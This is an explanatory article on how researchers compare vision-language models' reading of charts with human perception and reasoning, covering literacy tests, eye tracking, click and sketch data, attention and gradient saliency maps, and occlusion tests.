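# Measuring how closely vision-language models' reading of charts matches human reasoning

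## What is being compared when a model and a person read the same chart?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. In chart question answering, the image is a chart and the text is a question about it, and the model has to answer from the picture without the underlying data table. People do the same when they look something up in a graph, and psychologists have long studied how they do it. VLMs now answer many of these questions correctly, so researchers have begun to ask whether a model that gives the same answer as a person reaches it in a similar way.

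"Alignment" in this literature means correspondence between a model's reading of a chart and human perception and reasoning, rather than the word's usual meaning in AI safety, which is whether a model's goals are the ones its developers and users would want.

### The tests, and one question from them

Many comparisons borrow their questions from tests of visualization literacy, the ability to read and interpret charts. The most widely used is the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), which dates from 2016. It has 53 multiple-choice questions on 12 types of chart, from line charts to treemaps, covering eight tasks such as retrieving a value, finding an extreme or comparing two quantities. People get 25 seconds per question and may skip questions. To discourage guessing, the corrected score is R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W is the number of wrong answers and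 C is the number of options per question. A wrong answer loses a whole point on a true-or-false question and a third of a point on a question with four options.

Because the full test can take 22 minutes, *Mini-VLAT* (Pandey and Ottley, 2023) cuts it to 12 questions, one for each chart type, and redraws the charts with newer data. The shorter test takes about five minutes. When 30 people took both tests, their scores correlated at 0.75. That is high enough to rank people roughly, but one question per chart type is weak evidence of how a person or model handles that type.

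Both tests measure comprehension, which *Read, Critique, or Sketch?* (2026) describes as how well a person can extract information from a chart. CALVI, by contrast, measures how well people handle misleading designs such as inverted axes, and its scores correlate only somewhat with mini-VLAT scores. A model that reaches the human average on VLAT has therefore matched people at extracting information, but it may still misread a misleading chart that they would read correctly.

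The running example is a question about a line chart of monthly oil prices: roughly how much did the price of a barrel rise between April and August 2020? Mini-VLAT's own question about this chart is simpler, covering only the price in February 2020. The two-date question resembles an item in the longer VLAT. In *Reading Between the Pixels* (2024), Nobre, Zhu and colleagues gave 120 people the longer test's questions with mini-VLAT's chart designs. Dong and Crisan drew on that study in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025), and they quote the April-to-August question.

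### How a person answers it

A chart consists of marks, the shapes that stand for data, and the elements needed to interpret them. In the oil chart, the mark is a line running through one point per month. The encoding is the rule that ties data to a visual property. Here, the month sets a point's horizontal position and the price sets its height. The axes, with their ticks and labels, let a reader turn position back into months and dollars. A legend lets a reader do the same with colour or size. A single line needs no legend, but a chart that stacks several coloured areas does.

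Nobre and colleagues divide answering a chart question into five stages, which fit the oil question well. Someone poses the question. The reader translates it into a visual query (find two points on the line and compare their heights), grasps the layout (months run left to right, dollars bottom to top), and decodes the values by tracing from each point across to the price axis. Finally, the reader puts the answer together by subtracting April's price from August's.

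People go wrong at each of the three middle stages. On this same chart, one participant gave February's price as 40 dollars when the correct answer was 50, explaining that the price had changed a lot during February, so an average seemed right. The participant looked at roughly the right part of the chart and did sensible arithmetic, but mistook the line between the February and March points for daily prices in February. The mistake was unusual, and the oil question is easy by human standards, since participants got 92% of the line-chart questions right, against 47% for stacked area charts.

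### How a model answers it

Dong and Crisan describe the most widely used VLM design, known as early fusion. Software resizes the chart image and cuts it into square patches of, say, 16 by 16 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch becomes a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 such lists. A neural network called an image encoder turns the sequence into embeddings, vectors that represent what the patches contain. Developers train the encoder beforehand on images paired with text, so its embeddings are already partly associated with words. An adapter then converts the embeddings into the form the language model takes as input.

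Meanwhile, a tokenizer splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The VLM joins the image vectors and text tokens into a single sequence and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention moves information between positions in the sequence, and numbers called attention weights set how much moves from one position to another. Self-attention can link the word "April" in the question to the patch with the April label, and that patch to the piece of line above it. After the last layer, the model generates its answer one token at a time.

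The model receives every patch at once, with nothing that corresponds to eye movement, so "where it looked" can only mean which patches had more influence on its answer. Its design also doesn't force it to find April, then August, and then subtract. It may have learned a procedure like this in training, or something else that usually gives the same number.

Dong and Crisan's tests of ChartGemma, a small VLM tuned on chart questions, suggest that the extra steps matter. The model gave the February price correctly in all ten runs, where an answer within 2 of the true value counted as correct. It failed the April-to-August question, which needs two such readings and a subtraction, until the researchers spelled out the steps in the prompt.

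### Five things to compare

There are at least five respects in which a model's reading of the oil chart could match a person's.

| What to compare | What a match would look like on the oil question |
|---|---|
| Answers | Both give the same figure for the rise |
| Errors | Both fail on the same questions, or give the same wrong figure |
| Places looked at | The April and August points and the price axis stand out in the person's eye movements and in the model's attention |
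| Features the answer depends on | Moving the August point changes both answers; recolouring the line changes neither |
| Order of steps | Both find the points, then read the prices, then subtract |

These can come apart, and most of the difficulty in this field comes from treating a match on one as if it settled another.

Oil prices in 2020 are public record, and they were dramatic enough to be widely written about. According to the US Energy Information Administration's note *Crude oil prices briefly traded below $0 in spring 2020*, American crude fell below zero on April 20 and prices were fairly stable in the second half of the year. A model trained on such text could produce a plausible figure for the rise without using the chart at all. Its answer would match a careful reader's, but it would have relied on entirely different features.

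Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models for this in *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*. On VLAT, whose charts mostly agree with the real world, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 80.1%, against a human average of 65.5%. On a version with the same kinds of chart and task but randomized data, the two models scored 93.3% and 66.2%. These figures come from a prompt that asked for a direct answer. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, GPT-5.5 did much better on both tests and its drop shrank from 14 points to 6. Such drops are hard to interpret because the model may have misread the new chart, or it may have decoded the chart correctly and then answered from what it had learned in training.

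So the researchers built a third test of 48 questions, in which the charts contradict well-known facts and the options include both the chart's answer and the real-world answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the chart's answer 91% of the time, GPT-5.5 49% and Grok 4.3 17%. Thirty people who took the same test without knowing that the charts were false chose the chart's answer 61% of the time and the real-world answer less often than chance. People made plenty of mistakes, but they rarely answered from memory, as several of the models usually did.

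The place can be right and the value wrong. One of the mini-VLAT questions asks for the price of peanuts in Seoul from a stacked bar chart. Dong and Crisan computed saliency maps for ChartGemma, which estimate how important each part of the image is for the output, and the map for this question picked out the correct bar and apparently the correct segment of it. The model still got the price right in only one run out of ten. On the oil chart the equivalent would be a model whose map lights up at April and August and whose answer is off by ten dollars because it has misjudged the heights. Comparing places would score that as a success. (How far such maps reflect what determined the answer is itself in dispute.)

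Even a correct answer that comes from the chart can involve a misreading. If a reader reads both prices as five dollars too high, the errors cancel in the subtraction and the calculated rise is still correct. Only a question about the price in a single month would reveal the mistake.

The order of steps is the hardest of the five to determine, partly because people don't all follow the same one. Someone could answer the oil question by judging the vertical gap between the two points against the scale, without reading either price. A model that did the equivalent would match that person while departing from the textbook procedure. Some evidence suggests that the levels can change together. When Dong and Crisan added their instructions (extract April's price, then August's, then subtract), ChartGemma's saliency map put more weight on the two points that people had marked when they sketched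 on the chart, and its answer became correct. This was one question and one model, and it doesn't show that the shift in emphasis produced the right answer.

### Why researchers want the comparison

Which of the five matters depends on what the comparison is for.

One motive for the comparison is trust. In *Benchmarking Visual Language Models on Standardized Visualization Literacy Tests*, Pandey and Ottley (2025) ask whether VLMs are reliable enough for settings full of data, and mention people with low vision among those who could benefit. These users may be unable to check the chart themselves, so they need to know that the model's answer depends on it. Resemblance to human gaze is at best indirect evidence of this, and a model that used the right data points in a quite unhuman way would serve these users perfectly well.

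Designers have a different use for models, as stand-ins for readers. Testing a chart on people is slow and expensive, while a model could let a designer try out twenty versions in an afternoon. For this purpose, the model needs to make the same errors people do. A model that scores 99.7% where people average 65.5% doesn't help a designer find out which version will confuse readers. One remedy is to instruct the model to answer as a reader with low or high visualization literacy. Panda (2026) explains how to do this in *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* but is wary of it. The model's simulated mistakes may be too coherent to resemble the unsystematic failures of a real novice, and there is no reason to expect a model to reproduce the known biases of human vision, such as the tendency to compress differences in area. Panda would use the method only for early exploration and quick comparisons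 between designs, not for final evaluation or questions of accessibility.

Psychologists want a model of the reader for its own sake. *CHART-6* (Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing theories of how people understand graphs either don't specify the computations or rest on a narrow range of charts. A VLM's computations are at least explicit, and it accepts any chart. To count as a theory of human reading, however, it would have to fail where people fail and ideally go through comparable steps, which is far more than the other uses require. The eight models in that study, all older than the ones above, made different patterns of errors from people.

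The last motive is to train models. If people reliably mark the two points needed to answer the oil question, those marks could teach a model where to find its evidence, and Dong and Crisan suggest their step-by-step prompt as a start. They don't think a model needs to copy the whole human process. For training, a match in places or steps is useful only if the model then answers better on charts that nobody has marked.

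## How do researchers record which parts of a chart a person used?

To compare a model with people, researchers need human data that indicate which parts of a chart people relied on, such as gaze recordings, clicks, sketches or annotations. None of these measures reliance directly. An eye tracker records where a person looks, while a sketch shows what they drew when asked for an explanation. The two could differ considerably for the same person on the oil question (how much did a barrel's price rise between April and August 2020?).

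### Eye tracking

When people read a chart, their eyes pause on one spot and then jump to another, about four times a second. Researchers call the pauses fixations. The eyes have to keep moving because only the fovea, a small area of the retina, gives sharp vision, and it covers one or two degrees of the visual field, about the width of one or two little fingers at arm's length.

Laboratory eye trackers use infrared sensors and high-quality cameras, and their error is commonly below one degree (Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues, 2017, *BubbleView*). *ChartGaze* (Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average error of 0.42 degrees, or 16.8 pixels on the study's screen, with a tracker calibrated for each of its 32 student participants. This is precise enough to identify which wide bar someone looked at, but not always which data point. If the oil chart spaces its months 25 pixels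 apart, the average error is about two-thirds of a month, and the fovea takes in roughly two or three months at once. The recording would show that someone looked near the August end of the line, but not whether they read August or July.

The main drawback of eye tracking is that people have to come to the laboratory one at a time. Salamatian and colleagues paid most of their participants $7 for a 20-minute session. In *SalChartQA* (2024), Wang, Wang and colleagues note that earlier eye-tracking datasets of people working on chart tasks usually cover fewer than 100 charts.

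Webcam tracking estimates gaze from ordinary video of the eyes, so participants don't need to visit a laboratory. Shin and colleagues used it in 2022 to collect data on 10,960 chart images. The estimates are less accurate than those from laboratory tracking and depend on the camera, lighting and head position. Participants also have to let researchers film their faces. Shin's participants only had to recognise the type of chart, which depends less on small details than answering the oil question does.

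### From fixations to a gaze map

A tracker's output is a list of fixations, each with a position and a duration. To compare it with a model, researchers turn it into a gaze map, a heat map over the chart. Salamatian and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Add up the fixation time at each pixel.
2. Take the logarithm of the times, so that a few long fixations don't swamp the rest.
3. Blur the result with a Gaussian filter, which spreads each fixation into a smooth hill.

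The second step greatly reduces the differences in viewing time. Suppose a reader spends 900 milliseconds on the August point and 100 on the price axis. The natural logarithms of these times are 6.8 and 4.6, so a ratio of nine to one becomes about one and a half to one. Kim and colleagues ignore duration and count every fixation equally, which would give the two places equal weight.

In the third step, a fixation contributes exp(−d²/2σ²) of its full height to a pixel at distance d, where σ is the width of the blur. Researchers usually set σ to about one degree of visual angle, to allow for the size of the fovea and the tracker's error. On Salamatian's screen, one degree is 40 pixels.

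If a reader fixates equally on the April and August points, which are 100 pixels apart, the width determines how high the map is at June, halfway between them. The second column below gives that height relative to the height at the two points. The other columns come from an experiment in which Salamatian and colleagues trained a small VLM, TinyLLaVA-450M, to match human gaze maps made with each width. They then measured how well its attention correlated with the maps and how often it answered yes/no questions correctly.

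| Blur width σ | Height at June | Correlation with human map | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 9% | 0.277 | 62.9% |
| 40 pixels | 88% | 0.391 | 63.8% |
| 80 pixels | 113% | 0.490 | 61.5% |

With an 80-pixel blur, the two hills merge and the map peaks at June, where this reader never looked. The correlation is also highest at this width, although the model answers slightly less accurately. Salamatian and colleagues explain that with a blur this wide, a model can match the map by attending to large parts of the chart, which doesn't help it find the relevant part. The differences in accuracy are small and come from one model, but the correlation rises by three-quarters. Correlations from studies that use different blur widths are therefore not comparable.

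### Clicks in place of eye movements

BubbleView is a cheaper method that records mouse clicks instead of eye movements. Participants see a chart too blurred to read, and each click sharpens a small disc until they click somewhere else. The disc simulates foveal vision, and the blur simulates peripheral vision.

Kim and colleagues tested it on 202 charts that already had eye-tracking data from 33 people. The click maps and gaze maps correlated at 0.82 to 0.87. Disc size made no significant difference, although people complained about the smallest disc. Clicks from 10 to 15 people gave 97–98% of the score that the researchers projected for an unlimited number of people. The researchers also ranked titles, axes, legends and other elements by importance, and the rankings from clicks and from gaze correlated at 0.96.

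These are good results, but the two groups were doing different tasks. The people who clicked were writing a description of the chart, with no time limit. They took about three minutes per chart and clicked only once every two or three seconds. The people in the eye tracker looked freely at each chart for ten seconds as part of a memory test. Neither group was answering a question. Clicking is also slow and deliberate, so it probably misses the quick checks people make by eye with almost no effort.

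Wang and colleagues applied the method to question answering. They recruited 165 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and collected more than 74,000 answers to 6,000 questions about 3,000 bar, line and pie charts. At least ten people answered each question, averaging 19 clicks and 18 seconds per answer. Workers earned a dollar for 20 questions, and the researchers estimated the total cost at about a dollar per image, less than a laboratory study of this size would cost.

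The data are an imperfect human reference. Wang and colleagues discarded 1,010 sets of answers with an accuracy below about 35%. Some of these answers had nothing to do with the question, but the cut may also have removed people who were trying and misread the charts, which would make the remaining readers look more alike than people are. Charts also carry much of their information in labels, but the researchers avoided drawing conclusions about how people read text because nobody had validated BubbleView for that. The data probably also miss some easy visual judgements. Someone who can pick out the tallest bar through the blur may click only on its label, so the map won't show that they used the bar.

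Salamatian and colleagues preferred eye tracking partly because of a 2017 study by Tavakoli and colleagues, in which mouse-tracking data from 90 people did worse than eye-tracking data from 15. This doesn't rule out BubbleView, which records separate clicks rather than a moving cursor and did well on charts in Kim's tests. But nobody in these studies has shown that clicks and gaze agree for questions that depend on one small point in the chart.

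### Sketches, explanations and boxes

Gaze and click data show where on a chart people looked or clicked, but not why. To find out why people misread charts, Nobre and colleagues asked them to draw and explain. The 120 participants, aged 18 to 76, came from the crowdsourcing site Prolific, and each answered the VLAT questions for four of the 12 chart types. To discourage guessing, the researchers removed the multiple-choice options wherever the answer was a number and let people say they weren't sure. They also dropped four questions that all 150 people in the pilot studies had answered correctly. The median session took 25 minutes and paid $4.

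When someone answered wrongly or was unsure, the survey showed them the question again beside their answer. They marked the chart freehand with the mouse and wrote what had guided their decision and what had confused them. Of the 1,774 answers, 490 were wrong and came with a sketch and an explanation.

Two of the researchers independently sorted this material into translation, encoding and decoding barriers, one for each stage at which readers go wrong. Some people made mistakes in translating the question. When asked for the range of coffee prices over a period, many gave the first and last prices instead of the lowest and highest. Another person looked up Japan's silver medals when the question was about bronze.

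At the encoding stage, people read the segments of stacked charts as if each started from zero, mistook the ends of the axis for the smallest and largest values in the data, or didn't know how to estimate an average by eye. Such misunderstandings, particularly of what a chart's shapes and sizes represent, were the most common problem among both beginners and people who rated themselves as relatively skilled.

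When decoding a chart, a reader may pick the wrong mark, misread the axis, or use the wrong visual property, such as a circle's size when the question is about its position. On pie charts, some people gave a slice's angle as its percentage, so they reported a quarter of the pie as 90%. Many decoding mistakes followed from an earlier misunderstanding, but others seem to have been lapses of attention.

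Dong and Crisan, who later used these sketches as a human reference for ChartGemma, cite human accuracy of 0.47 to 0.94 across tasks, but these figures are the averages for the hardest and easiest chart types, stacked area charts and choropleth maps (maps with regions shaded by value). Accuracy varied much more across single questions. Only 10% of people could read a value from the stacked area chart, while everyone found the extreme value on the line chart. A reference built from typical readers of the stacked area question would consist almost entirely of mistaken readings, and whether it is still worth matching depends on the purpose.

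A more basic limitation is that the survey asked for sketches only after wrong or unsure answers. Yet Dong and Crisan describe how people annotated charts when they answered correctly, which seems to conflict with the published design. Some of those people may have corrected themselves while sketching. In 39 cases, participants noticed their own mistake while drawing, including one who realised that they had picked the wrong month. Nobre and colleagues see this as a reason to use sketching in teaching, but it is a problem for measurement because the drawing changed the reading it was supposed to record.

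Having annotators draw boxes or outlines is simpler and needs no special equipment, and the regions have exact edges. Kim and colleagues used outlines of chart elements such as the title and legend in their tests, along with masks that crowd workers had drawn over the parts of graphic designs they considered important. But a drawn region records an opinion about what matters rather than what anyone did. One annotator might box the April and August points on the oil chart, and another might add the price axis, which is needed to read either point's value. A box also gives everything inside it equal weight and doesn't show in what order or for how long a person used each part. An annotator who knows the answer can work backwards from it to decide which regions to mark.

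### How well people predict each other

Since people differ, no model can match all of them at once. Researchers therefore estimate a human ceiling, which is how well some people's data predict other people's, and treat it as the realistic maximum for a model.

Suppose four people answer the oil question and divide their looking time as follows.

| Reader | April point | August point | Price axis | Month labels |
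|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| D | 20% | 20% | 0% | 60% |

One way to score the overlap between two readers is to add up the smaller percentages from each column. A and B overlap by 80%, and C and D by 40%. The pairwise agreement is the average over all six pairs, which is 53%.

Split-half agreement divides the readers into two halves, averages the percentages within each half, and compares the averages. With A and B in one half and C and D in the other, the averages overlap by 60%. The other two ways of splitting the readers give 60% and 80%, so the mean is 67%. This is higher than the pairwise figure because averaging reduces the effect of individual habits, and it would normally rise further with more readers. The ceiling therefore depends on the method and the size of the group as well as on how much people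 agree.

A model that spreads its attention evenly, with 25% on each region, has an average overlap of 67.5% with the four readers. This is 127% of the pairwise ceiling, even though the model doesn't distinguish between the regions. The even spread scores well because it covers every region, whereas C and D each miss the region where the other looked most. When people agree less, a vague map can more easily score well against the ceiling.

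Wang and colleagues took 1,612 chart questions that at least four people had answered correctly and at least four wrongly, split each group at random and correlated the click maps of the two halves. The average correlation was 0.760 among people who answered correctly and 0.549 among those who answered wrongly. This difference makes sense if there are more ways to reach a wrong answer than a right one. Part of it may also come from group size, since most answers in the dataset were correct and larger groups produce smoother maps.

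In Kim and colleagues' tests, the conclusion depends heavily on the ceiling, which they measured by predicting each viewer's fixations from those of all the other viewers. They scored maps by rescaling each to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then averaging its values at the places people had fixated, so a score of zero is chance.

On one set of 51 charts, the ceiling was 1.42 and the clicks scored 1.30, or 92% of it. On 51 photographs the ceiling was 3.35, and the clicks scored 2.69, or 80%. By percentage, then, clicks are a better substitute for gaze on charts. Yet their raw score is twice as high on photographs, and the percentage favours charts because viewers there predicted each other so poorly. (The tasks differed too, as the people who clicked on photographs looked around freely and didn't write descriptions.)

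The 92% is a ratio of two scores, although Kim and colleagues interpret it as the share of fixations that clicks can predict. A percentage like this is hard to interpret without the raw score, the ceiling and the score of an uninformative map, such as the even one above.

### From gaze to reasoning

Even a precise map of where people looked, with close agreement between them, would be uncertain evidence of what they were thinking.

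People take in a lot without looking directly at it. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that the fovea supplies about half of the visual information that reaches the brain, and the periphery supplies the rest. A reader of the oil chart may see that the line rises after April without fixating on the stretch between April and August.

Time spent looking doesn't reliably measure importance either. Someone who goes back to the price axis three times may find it easier to look again than to remember the scale. Readers also fixate on some things that they consider and then reject. A person searching for August may pause on July, see the label and move on. July then appears on the map as evidence, although the person only ruled it out.

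The main reply is that when people have a task, their gaze follows it closely. The classic work on graphs is Carpenter and Shah's *A Model of the Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Graph Comprehension* (1998). In their account, a reader recognises a visual pattern, interprets it (as an increase, say) and connects it to the quantities named in the labels. Their eye-movement recordings fitted this account, as viewers looked back and forth between the lines and the labels many times, and did so more often when the graph was more complex.

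Newer data also show that how people explore a chart varies with the question. Wang and colleagues found that people explored the largest area for questions that compare values, 12.9% of the image on average, and the smallest, 8.4%, for questions about which item meets a condition. They also trained a model to predict the click maps. Its predictions correlated with the real maps at 0.674 when it received both the question and the chart, and at 0.575 when the researchers removed the part that processes the question. *ChartQC* (2025) instead presents a model that classifies the type of question from the chart and people's attention data.

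So gaze carries information about what a person is trying to do. But much of the evidence that it tracks individual steps depends on the order of fixations, as in Carpenter and Shah's cycles between lines and labels, and a gaze map discards that order. For the oil question, a person might sensibly look at April, the axis, August, and then the axis again, but the same four fixations in a random order would produce the same map.

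Two people can look at the same parts of a chart in the same order and understand them differently. Nobre and colleagues asked a participant for the price of peanuts in Seoul on a stacked bar chart, the same question on which ChartGemma's saliency map highlighted the right bar. The participant found the right segment and read its lower and upper edges as 35 and 42 dollars. The correct answer is about 6 dollars, found by subtracting the lower edge from the upper, but the participant mistook the edges for the lowest and highest prices of peanuts and answered 40. An eye tracker could have recorded the same fixations from someone who answered correctly. The researchers discovered the mistake only because they had asked for an explanation.

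## How can one tell which parts of a chart a model used?

Eye tracking can't be used on a model, so researchers have to infer which parts of a chart it used. They can inspect the numbers inside the model, change the image and see whether the answer changes, or ask the model. If a model correctly answers the oil question, four kinds of evidence could suggest that it used the April and August points.

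| Evidence | What researchers need | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Access to the model's internals | How strongly the model weighted each patch when moving information | Whether that information affected the answer |
| Attention combined with gradients | Access to the model's internals | Which attention weights would raise the model's output scores if they grew slightly | What would happen without the patch |
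| Hiding regions | Control over the image | Whether the answer depends on a region | How the model used the region |
| Stated locations and reasoning | The model's output | Where the model places the evidence when asked | Whether it reached its answer that way |

### Attention weights

Each layer of a model contains several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own attention weights. For every position in the sequence, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 across the positions it can draw on. Researchers can make a map from a single run of the model by taking the weights from one token to all the image patches and colouring each patch by its weight.

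However, a patch can have a large attention weight and contribute almost nothing. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that attention maps from the VLM LLaVA-1.5-7B kept highlighting the same few irrelevant patches, mostly in the background, whether the word in question was "knife" or "cup". The patches' internal vectors had extreme values in the same few dimensions as the token that marks the start of a text, which is known to attract attention in language models whatever the text is about. They call these patches visual attention sinks. When they blocked information from the sinks, the model performed about as well as before, whereas blocking the same number of random patches made it much worse.

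Attention also varies with position in the image. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, measured attention in four VLMs on 1,800 pairs of images and questions. Patches along the image border received 1.18 to 1.50 times as much attention as their number would predict, and in every model the most favoured patch was in a corner. The regions that human annotators marked as needed for each answer covered the border only about half as much as chance would predict.

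This bias is a problem for charts because their axes and labels are usually near the edges. A model that favours the border regardless of content could appear to be using the price axis. Dong and Crisan found that ChartGemma's start-of-text token highlighted the axes and text, and they call the axes a logical place to begin reasoning about a chart. Their maps also use gradients, which should remove some of the sinks, but it would be worth ruling out a border bias before accepting that interpretation.

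Some attention heads are much more informative than the average. In *Gaze Heads* (2026), Gandikota and Bau showed the model Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips and asked about each panel in turn. They scored every head by how much attention it gave to the panel in question, and kept the top 100 of 1,152. Then they chose a panel and forced these heads to attend to it. The model's answer described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Redirecting random heads didn't work, and redirecting all of the heads made the output unusable. This is good causal evidence that attention in the selected heads helps determine which region the model describes.

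But a comic panel is far larger than a data point, and the oil question takes more steps than describing a picture. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) sorts heads by the step they serve and finds that gaze heads belong to the step in which the model reads a region's content. Gandikota and Bau's top 100 includes 23 of the 32 heads that the paper identifies for this step, but only 7 of 34 heads that serve other steps, such as binding and relaying information. On the oil chart, a map from gaze heads might show where the model reads a price but miss how it works out which point is August.

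### Attention combined with gradients

A gradient measures how much an output would change if some number inside the model increased slightly. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient should therefore remove patches that the model attends to without effect. Leem and Seo developed a method of this kind, attention-guided Grad-CAM, for models that sort images into classes. A classifier has one score for each class, so researchers can take the gradient of that score. A chart question has no such score because the answer is a string of tokens. Dong and Crisan adapted the method as follows:

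1. Run the model on the chart and question. At each position in the sequence, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Take the highest logit at each position and add them up to get a single number, y.
2. Work backwards through the model (backpropagation) to find the gradient of y with respect to every attention weight.
3. Replace negative gradients with zero and multiply each attention weight by its gradient.
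4. Add up the results over all the heads in a layer, and over several layers if desired.
5. Take the row for one token of the question and keep only the part that refers to image patches.
6. Rescale these values, arrange them in the shape of the image and lay them over the chart.

In symbols, the map for question token q is

L(q) = Σₖ Σₕ F(k, h, q) × max(0, ∂y/∂F(k, h, q)),

where F(k, h, q) is the row of attention weights for token q in head h of layer k, and the multiplication is patch by patch.

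Take a single head and three patches of the oil chart:

| Patch | Attention | Gradient | Value in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank corner | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| August point | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Price axis | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The blank corner has the most attention, but its negative gradient excludes it. The August point then has the highest value, six times that of the price axis.

Suppose a second head has attention of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and gradients of 1, 0 and 1. Its values are 0.1, 0 and 0.8, which bring the totals to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so the price axis now scores higher than the August point. Each head's map is calculated correctly, but the two maps give different impressions of what mattered most.

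The method has two less obvious limitations. First, the map shows only influences that push y up, because the third step cuts off negative scores. Without that cut-off, the blank corner would have scored −0.5, almost as large in magnitude as the August point's 0.6, so the corner did affect y, but in the opposite direction. Second, in the first step, Dong and Crisan define y over the whole sequence, including the question, where the model is predicting words it has already received. A patch could therefore score highly by affecting those predictions while doing little for the answer.

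### One question, many maps

Anyone using this method has to choose a layer and a token, and both choices greatly affect the resulting map. Dong and Crisan asked ChartGemma for Samsung's share of the smartphone market, shown in a pie chart. At layer 9, the map for the word "approximate" emphasised the outline of the pie. At layer 11 this emphasis was gone and the model seemed to prioritise text, and by layer 13 it had apparently found the Samsung wedge. Across chart types, layer 13 generally localised the answer best. The map for the question mark emphasised both the outline and the wedge. Dong and Crisan suggest that the question mark token collects information from earlier words, but say there is no clear explanation for such differences.

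A model with 18 layers and a question of 12 tokens would give 216 maps, one for each layer and token. Someone who searches them for one that resembles what a person would mark will probably find it. Dong and Crisan had to pick a representative map for their comparison with people, and layer 13 stood out partly because its maps made sense to a human reader. Some agreement with people is therefore built into the choice.

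A better procedure is to choose the layers on one set of images and test them on another. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) picked the layers whose attention best matched regions that people had marked as evidence, and found that about 100 examples were enough for a stable choice. The layers need to be chosen separately for each model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention focused on the relevant regions at around layers 16 to 26, while the best heads Gandikota and Bau found in Qwen3-VL-8B were mostly in layers 20 to 28.

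Looking at the row for a single token also misses some of the visual information, which is evidently spread across many positions. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine VLMs with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another run. Replacing the state of the last token left 90 to 98% of outputs unchanged. Replacing the whole sequence had a very different effect, which came almost entirely from the image tokens.

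Researchers must also choose how to turn raw attention scores into weights. The usual softmax function makes the weights add up to 1, so raising one patch's weight lowers the others and the map tends to be sharp. The sigmoid function scores each patch separately and highlights more of the image. Dong and Crisan found that sigmoid could work well on a photograph of a tiger but added noise on charts, so they mainly used softmax. But they used sigmoid to compare layers on the pie chart, to show a fuller range of the model's focus.

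The wording of the question can also change the map. When Dong and Crisan asked about a "decreasing" trend, ChartGemma's map highlighted the parts of the chart that went down. When they changed the word to "falling", that connection seemed to disappear, although "rising" worked about as well as "increasing" on all but the area chart. Few people would look at a different part of a chart because of such a change. The model may process the two words differently, in which case the map is accurate and the model is sensitive to wording. Or the map may be unstable while the model's use of the chart stays much the same. The maps alone can't show which explanation is right, and Dong and Crisan concede that interpreting them can be more of an art than a science.

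### Hiding parts of the chart

Occlusion tests whether an answer depends on a particular part of the chart. Researchers cover one patch with grey, run the model again and record how much the answer or its probability changes, then do the same for every other patch. If hiding the August point changes the answer and hiding other patches of the same size doesn't, the answer depended on that point. An 8 by 8 grid takes 65 runs, including one with the full image.

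Occlusion can miss evidence that appears twice. If the chart also prints the August price in a caption, hiding only the point or only the caption may leave the answer unchanged, so both would seem irrelevant. Even without a caption, the model might make a good guess from the line on either side of the grey square. The square could also look like a bar or a gap in the data, so researchers also hide random regions and try blurring instead of grey. When the data are available, a cleaner test is to redraw the chart with the August price ten dollars higher and see whether the model's answer rises by ten dollars.

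*AnswerMap* (2026) reverses occlusion by showing the model only one strip of the image at a time. The model answers whether the strip contains what the query describes, and its scores for "yes" and "no" give a probability of "yes". This takes 16 runs, one for each of eight horizontal and eight vertical strips. The method then multiplies the two probabilities wherever strips cross. If the row and column through the August point get 0.9 and 0.8, their shared cell gets 0.72. Unlike occlusion, which tests whether a region is necessary when the rest of the image is visible, this method tests whether a strip is sufficient on its own.

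To compare methods, the researchers greyed out the eighth of the image covered by each map's eight highest-scoring cells, then asked the question again. The figures below are for Qwen3-VL-4B on questions about text in images that it had originally answered correctly.

| Source of the map | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% |
| Attention combined with gradients (a method called T-MM) | 36.8% |
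| Attention, best layer | 18.8% |
| Random region | 8.2% |

Gradients made a considerable difference here. On a second set of questions, about objects and their relations, hiding the regions with the most attention changed only 3.0% of answers, compared with 4.5% for random regions. The comparison favours the top two methods because they build their maps by removing parts of the image, as the test does. AnswerMap's lead over occlusion also shrinks to less than one percentage point on the three other models tested, so its main advantage is that it needs a quarter as many runs.

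I would expect trouble on charts, where these tests have not been run.

A horizontal strip through the August point would leave out the month labels, and a vertical strip would leave out the price axis, so neither contains enough to read the value. The oil question also needs two points at different heights. If both points get high scores, the map highlights four cells, including two empty ones where April's row crosses August's column and August's row crosses April's column.

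### Faithful and plausible maps

A saliency map is plausible if it looks right to a person, and faithful if it reflects what determined the model's output. Comparing a map with human gaze or sketches measures plausibility. If the map is also faithful, the comparison provides evidence about the model. Otherwise, close agreement with people may only reflect how the researchers made the map.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic warning that a plausible map may not show what a model used. The researchers replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what the models had learned. A faithful map should then change a great deal. Grad-CAM's maps did, but those from another popular method, Guided Backpropagation, stayed the same. In a second test, the researchers trained models on randomly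 shuffled labels, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in an image without using the model.

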